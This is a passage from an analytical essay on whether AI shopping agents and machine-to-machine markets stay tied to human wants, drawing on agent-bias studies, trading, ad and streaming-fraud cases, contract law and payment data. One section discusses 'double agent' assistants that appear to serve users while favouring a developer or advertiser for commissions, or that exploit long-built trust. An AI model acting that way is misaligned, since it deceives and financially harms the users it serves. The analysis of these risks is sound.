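Progress on other biases varies by company. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that search for information for biases including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. It found no confirmation bias in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, but an effect of more than 40 percentage points in two versions of GPT-5.6. If a user says they heard that one kettle is the quietest, an agent with this bias might look mainly for reviews that agree.

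AI agents' bias toward first offers has not clearly weakened. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, took the first offer every time in some tests, and the 2026 bargaining studies still found strong effects. But training can reduce the bias. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained selling agent pursued the buyer who opened at $10.50, slightly above the rest, and missed another who could pay up to $40.11. After training that rewarded better deals, the agent offered its list price to all three buyers before choosing one.

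It is less clear whether newer models still prefer AI-written text, because Żatuchin re-analysed the original choices and didn't test new models. Position bias on shop pages is also uncertain, since Meta's assistant Muse came out after most of these experiments.

### When presentation pays better than quality

Agents can be good enough to use and still give sellers the wrong incentive. Suppose a kettle maker can spend a unit of effort on quality, such as a quieter kettle, or on machine-friendly presentation, such as wording that agents favour. (The numbers here are invented.) With human buyers, a unit of quality is worth 1.0 and a unit of this presentation is worth nothing. With agents, quality is worth 0.6, because they miss some of it, and presentation is worth 0.8. If agents make a share *p* of all choices, the two returns are:

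return on quality = 1.0 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p = 1 − 0.4p

return on presentation = 0 × (1 − p) + 0.8 × p = 0.8p

Presentation pays better when 0.8*p* is greater than 1 − 0.4*p*, which means that *p* must be above 1/1.2, or about 83%.

| Share of choices made by agents | Return on quality | Return on presentation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 83% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

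If *a* is what quality is worth with agents and *b* is what presentation is worth with them, the threshold is:

threshold = 1 / (1 + b − a)

A slightly better agent, with *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0.75, raises the threshold to 95%, while a worse one, with *a* at 0.4 and *b* at 1.0, lowers it to about 63%. Once agents reward quality at least as much as presentation, the threshold reaches 100% or more, so makers never gain more from improving presentation than from improving quality, even if agents make every choice. Agents can therefore judge kettles imperfectly and still give makers a reason to improve them.

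Quality could suffer well before presentation becomes more valuable to the maker than quality. If a unit of quality costs the maker 0.9, it stops being worthwhile when its return, 1 − 0.4*p*, falls below 0.9, which happens once agents make more than a quarter of the choices. Presentation is worth only 0.2 at that point. The loss occurs because agents overlook quality, not because sellers tailor their presentation to them. Better descriptions might even reduce the loss by making a quiet kettle easier for an agent to recognise.

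Agents' share of online orders is still far below either threshold. But a shop where unusually many customers use agents could pass one much sooner than the average shop. An assistant that draws up a shortlist also makes part of the choice, even if a person places the order.

### Human buyers are swayed too

The example overstates how well people choose, because they also respond to packaging, advertisements and whatever is on the eye-level shelf. Suppose that packaging designed for people is worth 0.8 with human buyers and nothing with agents. If agents make up a share *p* of buyers, its return is 0.8 × (1 − *p*), so sellers waste less effort on it as *p* rises. Agents make the market less responsive only if they reward quality less, relative to presentation, than people do.

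The experiments give only partial evidence on how agents' choices compare with people's. Allouah and colleagues note that people also favour high-ranked products and badges, but they didn't test people in the same shop. Buecheler and colleagues had no human group either, but they point out that low-stock warnings, which marketing research finds effective on people, barely affected any of the models they tested. An agent might therefore protect its user from a few tricks that work on people. Laurito and colleagues did ask people to judge some of the same texts, and their study is the clearest sign that agents can favour something that people don't.

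### Millions of purchases, a few models

People's mistakes vary more than a single model's do. Imagine a million buyers choosing between two equally good kettles. If each buyer tosses a coin, both kettles sell about 500,000, usually to within 1,000. If they all use one model that picks the left-hand kettle 60% of the time, that kettle sells about 600,000 and the other 400,000. Adding more buyers would bring the coin-toss split closer to 50/50, but the model's split would stay at about 60/40.

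This is the kind of shared error that Hadfield and Koh warn about. Competition between models helps only where their biases differ. In the mock shop, the preferences for different columns would partly cancel out, but the shared preference for the top row would not. The shared preference for AI-written text wouldn't cancel out either.

A model update can also change shared errors overnight. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its position bias from the bottom row to the top, which moved sales between products that hadn't changed. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. If an update to Muse, which places 53% of agents' orders on Forter's network, raised its rate of choosing the watch from 25% to 45%, the watch's share of all agents' fitness watch purchases would rise by about 11 points (0.53 × 20).

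A platform can profit from a consistent bias in agents' choices without intending to. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a shop that gives its best positions to the highest bidders. If agents favour those positions, the bidders win the orders, even if the shop doesn't know why. Buyers may get some compensation, since Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which the gap between agents' choices and people's preferences lowers prices enough to outweigh the agents' mistakes.

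Errors that many agents share are also easier to correct than errors that many people share, because one company can fix a model for all its users in a single update. But the company would have to find the error first, and users probably won't report it. The participants in Project Deal didn't notice a difference of two or three dollars on a $12 item, even after seeing the results from both models. If every agent made the same mistake, users would have no better result to compare theirs with.

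## What happened in markets where machines already deal with machines?

Shopping agents are too new to show whether people eventually catch errors common to many agents. But programs have traded stocks and bought advertising space from one another for well over a decade, mostly without anyone looking at individual deals. That is long enough for these markets to have drifted away from human purposes, if that is what happens when people stop watching.

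### Trading faster than anyone can watch

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and usually hold very little at the end of the day. By most estimates, they account for about half of US share trading. People at these firms choose the strategies and set limits on losses, but nobody reviews individual trades before they happen. The firms seek profit by trading with pension funds and savers who want to buy or sell shares, whose value ultimately depends on what companies earn.

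Automation seems to have made trading cheaper for ordinary investors, at least at first. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares on the New York Stock Exchange. An investor who buys a share and immediately sells it loses that gap.

The race to be fastest offsets some of the gain. When news moves a price, several programs rush to trade at the old price before anyone can withdraw it. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) found about one such race a minute in each of the largest London shares in 2015. The paper estimates that the races cost investors 0.0042% of the value traded. That is 42 cents on a $10,000 trade, or about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

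On 6 May 2010 the programs failed visibly. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, recalls in *Crash Cart* that markets were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and that by mid-afternoon sellers had trouble finding buyers. One investment firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes before recovering, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

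The firm had set its program to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. High-frequency programs bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. If such trading raised the volume to 30,000 contracts a minute, the firm's program would sell 2,700 in the next, even though no new buyers wanted to hold them.

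The official report's lessons, reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), include a warning that high trading volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, the ability to sell without moving the price much. Inferring demand from volume is much the same error as inferring readership from page requests.

Many of the usual buyers withdrew, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges cancelled the trades furthest from normal prices. In June the SEC, which regulates American share trading, approved circuit breakers that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price had moved 10% within five minutes. Regulators later replaced these with limits on how far a price can move from its recent average. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the official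 inquiry's final findings to 30 September, after the SEC had approved the circuit breakers.

No comparable rule has ended the speed race, which was still visible in the London data five years after the crash. Hardly any investor would notice a loss of 42 cents.

### Advertisements bought while a page loads

When someone opens a page, its code offers each empty advertising space to an online exchange, along with the page's address and any information it has about the visitor. The exchange passes these details to programs that bid on advertisers' behalf. The programs reply within about a tenth of a second, and the winner's advertisement appears. The advertiser's staff have already chosen a budget, an audience and a target, such as a low price per advertisement seen, but they almost never look at the page.

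Some site owners build pages for these auctions. They buy cheap visits through sensational links, then crowd the page with advertisements. Suppose an owner pays two cents for a visit and shows 20 advertisements that earn a fifth of a cent each. The visit brings in four cents, so the owner makes money even if the visitor finds nothing worth reading. These made-for-advertising sites did well on common measures, such as whether an advertisement had appeared on screen, so bidding programs kept buying from them.

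In 2023, the Association of National Advertisers examined $123 million of ad purchases by 21 marketers and found that about 15% of the money had gone to made-for-advertising sites. Only 36 cents of each dollar paid for an ad that a person could see on an acceptable site. Another 29 cents went in fees to the companies that run the bidding and selling software. The other 35 cents went to made-for-advertising sites, bot traffic, and ads that nobody could see or that the advertiser couldn't measure.

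ANA (2025) put made-for-advertising sites at 0.39% of spending in the third quarter of 2025, half the share of the quarter before. Part of the fall from 15% may reflect a change in what the ANA measured. Its 2023 study covered the open web, but television delivered over the internet made up 45.6% of spending in the later figures. If none of that television money went to such sites, their share of the remaining spending would still be only about 0.7%.

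Advertisers also moved their spending from open marketplaces, where anyone can buy, to private ones, where the seller offers space only to selected buyers. People were again deciding whom to deal with, while software made the individual purchases. According to Reed Smith, a law firm that summarised the 2023 study, 59% of spending went through open marketplaces, which tended to produce more made-for-advertising placements. By the second quarter of 2025, nearly 88% of spending went through private marketplaces.

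The repair is incomplete. Fiducia (2026), which helps produce the ANA's figures, reports that 45.1% of spending reached suitable advertisements in the second quarter of 2026. It calls this a new high, but the ANA gave 47.1% for the third quarter of 2025, so the two figures probably don't measure exactly the same thing. The ANA also found a wide gap between advertisers in early 2026. The better-performing group turned 54.0% of its spending into suitable advertisements, and the weaker group 32.1%.

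These advertisers had joined a programme to check their own spending, so others may have improved less. They were also correcting their own loss. Readers who followed a sensational link to a useless article also lost something, but only the advertisers could cut off the site's income.

### Songs that nobody heard

Streaming fraud comes closer to a closed loop because both the music and the audience can be artificial. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes how a North Carolina musician used software to generate billions of plays of songs he owned. At times he had 10,000 active accounts on services such as Spotify and Apple Music. Smith made all the important decisions, and the software carried them out repeatedly.

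Each service puts a share of its revenue into a royalty pool and divides the pool according to plays:

payment = royalty pool × own plays / all plays

Suppose the pool holds $1,000 and people play 200,000 songs, so that each play earns half a cent. If bots add 50,000 plays, each play earns 0.4 cents and the bots' owner collects $200. The service pays out $1,000 either way, so the whole $200 comes from other musicians.

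In October 2017 Smith calculated that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would earn $99,216 a month, or about $95 per account. He typically used family plans, which cost about $15 a month in the United States for up to six people, so an account might cost him as little as $2.50. Nearly all of the difference came from subscriptions paid by people, so the scheme depended on human subscribers even though it didn't need human listeners. If every subscriber had been one of his bots, the royalty pool would have held less than he was paying in, and he would have lost money on every account.

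A music distributor warned Smith in March 2018 that one of his songs showed signs of fraud, and in October it told him that several services had complained. That month he wrote to two partners that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". The head of an AI music company began supplying thousands of songs a week, which Smith credited to invented artists such as Calm Knuckles and Camel Edible. Because AI produced so many songs, no single one had to be played very often, which made the fraud much harder to detect.

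Michael Smith's tracks still had 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music's family plans in April 2023, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Smith bought family-plan accounts, so this doesn't mean that he had more plays than Swift overall.

One streaming service accused Smith of fraud in 2019 and withheld money, but others kept paying. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes royalties to American songwriters, stopped paying him in March and April 2023. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reports that the collective had asked how anyone could write so much music so quickly.

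Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024, six and a half years after the first warning, alleging that he had stolen more than $10 million in royalties. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy and agreed to give up just over $8 million. On 6 October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, though prosecutors had wanted nearly four years. His was the first conviction for streaming fraud in the United States, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026).

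Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had no real impact on any artist or songwriter. Prosecutors disputed this, and $8 million is a real loss however many people share it. But each musician's share of the loss was probably too small to notice in a royalty statement, which helps explain why the fraud lasted. The streaming services could see the plays, but the fraud didn't increase what they paid out, and they earned money from the bots' accounts.

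### Agents on a forum of their own

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Security researchers soon found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind them. The forum had seemed not to need people, since within days of its opening agents were debating whether they were conscious and had founded a religion called Crustafarianism.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one that posts when its owner tells it to should be irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

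coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One that waits one hour three times and then 13 hours has the same average interval but scores about 1.3. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six topics that had drawn press attention, including the religion, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

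Irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is directing an agent. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may also become active because another agent mentions it, or stop because its owner's laptop is off. *Form Without Function* (2026) studied 100 of the most active agents and found that 99 acted irregularly, yet their typical gap between actions was under four minutes, a pace no person could keep up. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used other timing tests and classed only 8.8% or 20.1% of its agents as controlled or influenced by people, depending on the test.

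Li tested the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular agents dominated the first six hours after the restart, as the theory predicts. But Li reports an unusually high share of regular agents over the next few days, and attributes this to their resuming before their owners returned. That explanation can't be right if owners had to reconnect them. Together, the studies leave the human-influenced share anywhere from under a tenth to over half.

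An agent that posts on a perfectly regular schedule may still be doing what somebody asked. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners leave their agents much more freedom than others. By the time an agent makes its first scheduled post, those files have already determined much of what it will do, so the timing of a post can at best show who started it, not whose wishes it served.

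Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, analysed 2.19 million posts from the first two months and found that 62.8% were transactions in digital tokens rather than conversation. To claim tokens, an agent posted a short line of code, and a program outside the forum read it and credited the agent. Machines wrote these posts for other machines, and only 8.2% of the posts received any comment. But the agents' owners had set them up to collect tokens, which the owners could move to a digital wallet and presumably hoped to sell.

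The rush for tokens was brief. On 9 February, token posts made up 96% of the day's total, but by March ordinary discussion was about as common. Each token had a limited supply, so agents may have claimed most of what was worth having. Four accounts, probably under common control, wrote about a third of all comments in Li's early data, posting nearly all of them on 5 February. After the site's operators intervened, the four accounts' share fell to 0.5%.

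### Which losses people corrected

People had stopped looking at individual deals in all of these markets, and in most they had stopped making individual choices too. Yet none shows clear purpose decoupling, meaning activity that no longer serves anything people want. Some of the problems lasted much longer than others.

| Problem | Who lost | Who acted | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Investors who traded at absurd prices | Exchanges and regulators | Minutes for prices, about five weeks for the first new circuit breakers |
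| Speed race in share trading | Investors, by cents per trade | Nobody has ended it | Still present in 2015 |
| Made-for-advertising sites | Advertisers | Advertisers | About two years after the ANA measured the loss |
| Streaming fraud | Musicians and songwriters, a little each | The songwriters' collective, then prosecutors | Five years from the first warning to the collective's halt, six and a half to charges |
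| Flood of comments on Moltbook | The forum and its users | The forum's operators | Days |

Correction came quickly when the loss was large and visible and fell on somebody who could stop it. The degree of automation had little to do with the speed of correction. Share trading was the fastest and most automated of these markets, and it got its first new safeguards within weeks of the crash, while a fairly simple set of bots collected royalties for years. Advertisers were losing a lot of money and could have stopped it, but the loss wasn't visible until the ANA measured their spending. A single musician's loss met none of the three conditions, so musicians had to rely on an organisation that could see everybody's royalties at once.

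When an agent pays two dollars too much for a kettle, the loss is more like those from the speed race than those from the flash crash. Each buyer has little reason to investigate, and the shop that gains has no reason to complain. Someone who compared thousands of purchases might find the pattern, as the songwriters' collective did, but only if they could get the records and wanted to look for it.

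These cases probably make correction look more reliable than it is, because the table can't include undiscovered fraud. Savers, advertisers and subscribers also supplied nearly all the money in these markets, so the machines' activity would have shrunk if people had stopped paying. That safeguard might not last, and none of these markets shows what would happen if machines could earn what they needed from one another.

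## Could web activity stay tied to people even if agents do the browsing and buying?

People supplied the money in all the automated markets that have run long enough to study, and a sceptic can argue that this will stay true with shopping agents, because an agent still pays with somebody's card. The sceptic can also cite the law, the long history of delegation, the failings of advertising and how slowly people change their habits. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

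### Agents spend other people's money

Buyers can still return a bad kettle that an agent chose, and a seller that gets enough returns has to improve its kettles or close. By this argument, people keep much the same influence over shops as they had when they browsed for themselves.

The argument assumes that buyers can tell when an agent has chosen badly. Suppose checking a purchase takes 20 minutes, which the buyer values at $10. She has reason to check only if she expects to find an overpayment of more than $10. If a million buyers each overpay by $2, they lose $2 million in total, but none of them has a reason to check. A consumer magazine could check a thousand of the purchases for about $10,000, so anyone who can get the records can find the problem cheaply.

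Comparing prices could also become harder. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) describes a possible "market of one", in which the buyer's agent and the seller's agent bargain over each sale separately. A buyer would then learn little from what other buyers paid.

A buyer's money gives her influence only if another seller offers something better. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory and real-market studies in which independent pricing programs ended up charging more than competitive prices. They add that a company could sell agents to several competing shops and profit because those agents are good at keeping prices high. A buyer could then overpay even if she switched shops.

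Many agents also act for firms rather than individuals. A hotel chain's agent will look for kettles that rarely break and come with a bulk discount, and guests will get quiet ones only if they complain or book elsewhere. Each extra firm between the user and the maker may fail to pass on what the user wants. This reply is weaker than the one about small losses, because hotels bought kettles for their guests long before AI, and a hotel that displeases its guests still loses their money.

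### Whose purchase is it in law?

American law has long allowed programs to make binding contracts for people. The main source is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual".

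The official comments call such a program a tool, and hold its user responsible because a tool has no will of its own. In one example, a carmaker's computer orders parts when the data it receives fall within preset limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment. Two such programs can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, according to West Virginia's version of the rule, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*. The drafters had fairly simple programs in mind, but they foresaw that AI might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

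UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, took a similar approach in a model law adopted in 2024. The UN General Assembly's resolution on it, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), passed without a vote that December. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they haven't, an action carried out by an automated system counts as the act of whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

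For unclear cases, UNCITRAL's guide to the law suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, among other things. The guide explains that the drafters avoided calling a system's output a "decision" because the word might imply that the system had a will.

Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on an agent's action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. If an agent told to buy one kettle orders 400, a shop that should have spotted the mistake probably couldn't hold the user to the order. But if the agent buys one kettle for $2 too much, the contract stands and the user pays. The biases that agents have shown in experiments mostly produce small errors like this, which the article doesn't cover.

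The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. The European Law Institute expects legislation to take time, and its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* provides contract terms that businesses can use in the meantime.

These rules determine who has to pay, but not whose wants shape the market. A shop that has sold a noisy kettle under a valid contract has no legal reason to stock quieter ones. The American act also counts corporations and trusts as persons, so the "person" behind an order may not be a human being. And UNCITRAL's model law does not cover the relationship between a user and the company that supplies her agent, although that company has the most influence over how the agent chooses.

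### Amazon against the shopping agents

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity tested whether an agent's visit to a shop counts as its user's visit. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. Perplexity said Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's income from advertising and upselling.

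On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's finding that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users of agents to prosecution. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down a further request from Amazon on 10 September. The court had written in its August opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

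The ruling supports the sceptic, but it covers only what "access" means under the hacking law and a similar Californian statute. A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) noted that claims for breach of those terms might survive.

Amazon soon turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on 20 September Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's choice not to take part. It also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details.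 Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

Even if a customer wants an agent to shop for her, and a court treats the agent's visit as her own, the shop can still try to keep the agent out. It may have good security reasons, but a very large shop could also block outside agents to steer people toward its own assistant. Amazon complains that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, but some customers may use an agent precisely to avoid those parts.

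In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves. He worries that people could get into serious legal trouble just because they hadn't checked every site's terms. He also acknowledges that website operators need some legal power to fend off attacks, but says they tend to claim more than they should.

### Buyers, brokers and index funds

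People have long bought things through others. A department store's buyer rejects hundreds of coats that customers never see, and a broker trades shares for clients who couldn't name the seller. Hadfield and Koh cite an old result in economics that people often do better when they negotiate through someone less desperate for a deal than they are. Someone hiring a human negotiator is limited to the temperaments of the people available, but could in theory choose the temperament of an AI agent.

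But a human buyer knows that a loud kettle is annoying without being told, and in most of these arrangements people could check the delegate's work. Index funds are a harder test because they involve hardly any judgement about what to buy. A typical index fund holds shares in every company on a list, in proportion to each company's market value. If the list has two companies, one worth $60 billion and the other $40 billion, the fund puts 60 cents of every dollar into the first, and nobody at the fund has to consider whether either is well run.

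This works because other investors do consider it. When their opinion of the second company improves, its share price rises, and so does the value of the fund's holding. The fund in effect copies their judgement, which it couldn't do if every investor were an index fund.

A shopping agent that relies on sales figures would copy other buyers in much the same way. Suppose that a share *q* of buyers use such agents and the rest choose for themselves. If the agents as a group divide their purchases in proportion to last month's sales, as an index fund would, then:

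quiet kettle's new share = *q* × its old share + (1 − *q*) × its share among people who choose

If the quiet kettle has 40% of sales and its share among people who choose rises to 60%, its share of sales will gradually approach 60% too, because each month the remaining gap shrinks to *q* times its previous size.

| Share of buyers who copy | Time for sales to close half the gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 month |
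| 90% | About 7 months |
| 99% | Nearly 6 years |
| 100% | Never |

A small minority of people who choose for themselves can therefore steer the whole market, though slowly. The result is much worse if every agent simply buys the bestseller. If that is the loud kettle, it gets all the agents' purchases and 40% of everyone else's:

loud kettle's share = *q* + 0.4 × (1 − *q*)

This is more than half whenever *q* is above one-sixth. If just 17% of buyers copy, the loud kettle stays the bestseller indefinitely, even though three in five of the people who choose for themselves prefer the quiet one. An agent that has to pick a single kettle could easily copy the bestseller too, and the agents in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop favoured products with an "Overall Pick" badge.

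Real agents look at more than sales. Ratings should also help, since people can mark a kettle down for noise even if an agent chose it. The example of index funds therefore partly supports the sceptic. People can delegate their choices to something that exercises no judgement, as long as enough others still choose for themselves or say what they think of the product afterwards.

### Whom the agent works for

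Agents might serve people better than advertising-funded websites have. Websites don't have to entertain an agent, and an agent can compare more offers than a tired shopper would. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which an AI adviser skews its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price. A single shopper couldn't do this, because the monopolist would hardly notice losing one sale.

Whether agents do this depends on who builds them and who pays. Stocker and Lehr use the term "double agent" for one that appears to serve its user while favouring a "shadow principal", such as its developer or an advertiser. If people stop looking at web pages, companies may move some of their advertising budgets into AI development, which would give them a less visible way to influence what people buy.

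Suppose an assistant's owner earns a $2 commission on one kettle and nothing on another that would suit the user better. (These numbers are invented.) The owner does better by recommending the right kettle if:

chance that the user notices and leaves × value of keeping her > commission

Suppose an agent's owner earns a $2 commission on a bad recommendation, and the user is worth $50 to the owner. If there is a 1% chance that the user notices and leaves, the recommendation costs the owner 50 cents on average, so it is still profitable. At a 10% chance, it costs $5 and is no longer profitable. If the user instead pays a subscription of $20 a month, she is worth $240 over a year, and even a 1% chance of losing her costs $2.40, which is more than the commission. Charging users directly therefore makes honesty more profitable, but it doesn't guarantee it, because the owner would still profit from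 bad recommendations that nobody could notice, however much users paid.

Good service can also make people less careful. Stocker and Lehr point out that the better an agent serves its user, the more she trusts and depends on it, and the more vulnerable she is if it stops serving her. In the example, her trust makes her less likely to notice when that happens, so a company could treat users well for years and then profit from their trust.

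### How fast people hand over

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They reject the idea that AI determines its own future, and expect its adoption to be slow and uncertain, like that of earlier technologies. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing methods, developing products, and the spread of those products, with early adoption coming before adaptation.

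Shopping fits this view fairly well so far, since people still place nearly all online orders themselves. But the number of orders placed by agents is growing so fast that this evidence could soon be out of date.

Competition may leave people less free to decide how much to delegate to agents. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", and argues that countries can't safely slow their defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. Firms face a similar pressure if a rival's agents can close a deal before the firm's own staff have read the offer.

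Households mostly don't. A woman who spends an afternoon choosing a kettle will not go out of business because her neighbour took ten seconds.

Scarce goods are an exception. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers grab seats for Hannah Montana concerts. A fan buying by hand would have had little chance against such software. If most buyers of concert tickets or cheap flights used agents, others might have to do the same to get any. Competition is therefore likely to make people leave business purchasing and the buying of scarce goods to agents well before it affects how they buy ordinary goods such as kettles.

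### Agents with money of their own

All these arguments assume that each agent has an owner who can be disappointed with the results. The hardest case for the sceptic would be an agent with no owner that holds its own funds, sells services to other agents and pays its own bills.

None of the agents in the evidence so far is ownerless. Shopping agents spend their users' money, the agents that collected tokens on Moltbook did so for their owners, and somebody has to fund even an agent that pays without asking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, compares parts of the internet to a conversation that is hard to follow because AI systems increasingly talk to one another there. Those systems could still have owners, even if a visitor can't follow what they say. The closest thing to an ownerless agent today is probably one that its owner has forgotten, which keeps buying services such as weather reports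 until the owner's card expires.

Ownerless agents couldn't support themselves just by trading with one another. Imagine three agents with $300 between them. In each round, the first pays the second $10, the second pays the third $10 and the third pays the first $10, so these payments cancel out. Each also pays a data centre $1 for computing. The group loses $3 a round and runs out of money after 100 rounds. More generally, as long as costs are higher than income:

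rounds until the money runs out = starting funds / (outside costs − outside income)

Trade among the agents doesn't appear in the formula, so they could report millions of dollars in sales to one another and still run out of money just as soon. To keep going, they would need enough income from outside the group, or their own computers and power supply, as in Critch and Russell's story of the production web. If the income came from selling things that people wanted, people would still influence the agents through what they chose to buy.

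An ownerless agent could also pay its costs from investments. With $1 million in an index fund that returned 4% a year after inflation, it would have $40,000 a year for computing and purchases, and would never need a customer. The fund's returns would still depend largely on companies that sell to people, but the agent's own activity wouldn't have to depend on what anyone wanted. Charitable foundations already work somewhat like this, since they can follow a founder's instructions long after the founder has died, but they have human trustees who can notice when the instructions no longer make sense.

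The law might not stop such an agent. If a trust owned it, the American act would treat the trust as a person and its purchases as valid. UNCITRAL's test would be hard to apply, because nobody would control the agent or benefit from it. The only candidate for responsibility might be the person who originally deployed it, so a court could hold someone responsible for purchases that no living person wanted. One such agent would be a minor waste of money, and it would take a great many, or very well-funded ones, to affect what shops sell.

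### What would break the sceptical case

The sceptical case depends mainly on whether people can find out that they are being badly served and take their money elsewhere. If they can, agents that serve other interests will lose customers, whoever built them. Otherwise, even a valid contract and a careful, gradual rollout won't give sellers a reason to please customers.

It is currently hard for people to find out when agents serve them poorly. Anthropic employees whose weaker agents got them worse deals didn't notice, and some of the companies whose records would reveal such patterns make money from those purchases.

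Leaving an agent is still easy in most cases, but it would become much harder if large shops allowed only their own assistants, or if the available agents all depended on the same few companies for income. People would lose even more of their influence over web activity if they no longer had money to spend.

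## Which indicators would show that people no longer steer the web?

If people can't easily tell when an agent serves them badly, someone else has to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, three of which suit the machine-facing web: how much AI systems spend without supervision, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much widely consumed content people still create. Researchers and companies have since published figures relevant to each.

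### Unsupervised spending

The closest measure of unsupervised spending is payments through x402, one of the protocols that revived the "402 Payment Required" code. Programs pay through public blockchains, so outsiders can count the payments. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) found $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions since May 2025. About half the money was left after Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

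Much of that half probably came from ordinary scripts, which leave the same record as an agent. Hodge's looser test counted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in price. The stricter test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Agents' share of the remaining $25.6 million was 7.5% ($1.9 million) on the looser test and 0.6% (about $150,000) on the stricter one. Both tests would miss an agent that keeps buying one service at one price.

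Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a lower total for x402, $15.0 million by April 2026, because it leaves out test payments and sham trades. Users' agents spent more through Link in four days of November than x402 handled in nearly a year. The number of payments, 109.6 million, makes x402 look much larger than the dollar total does.

### Decisions and approvals

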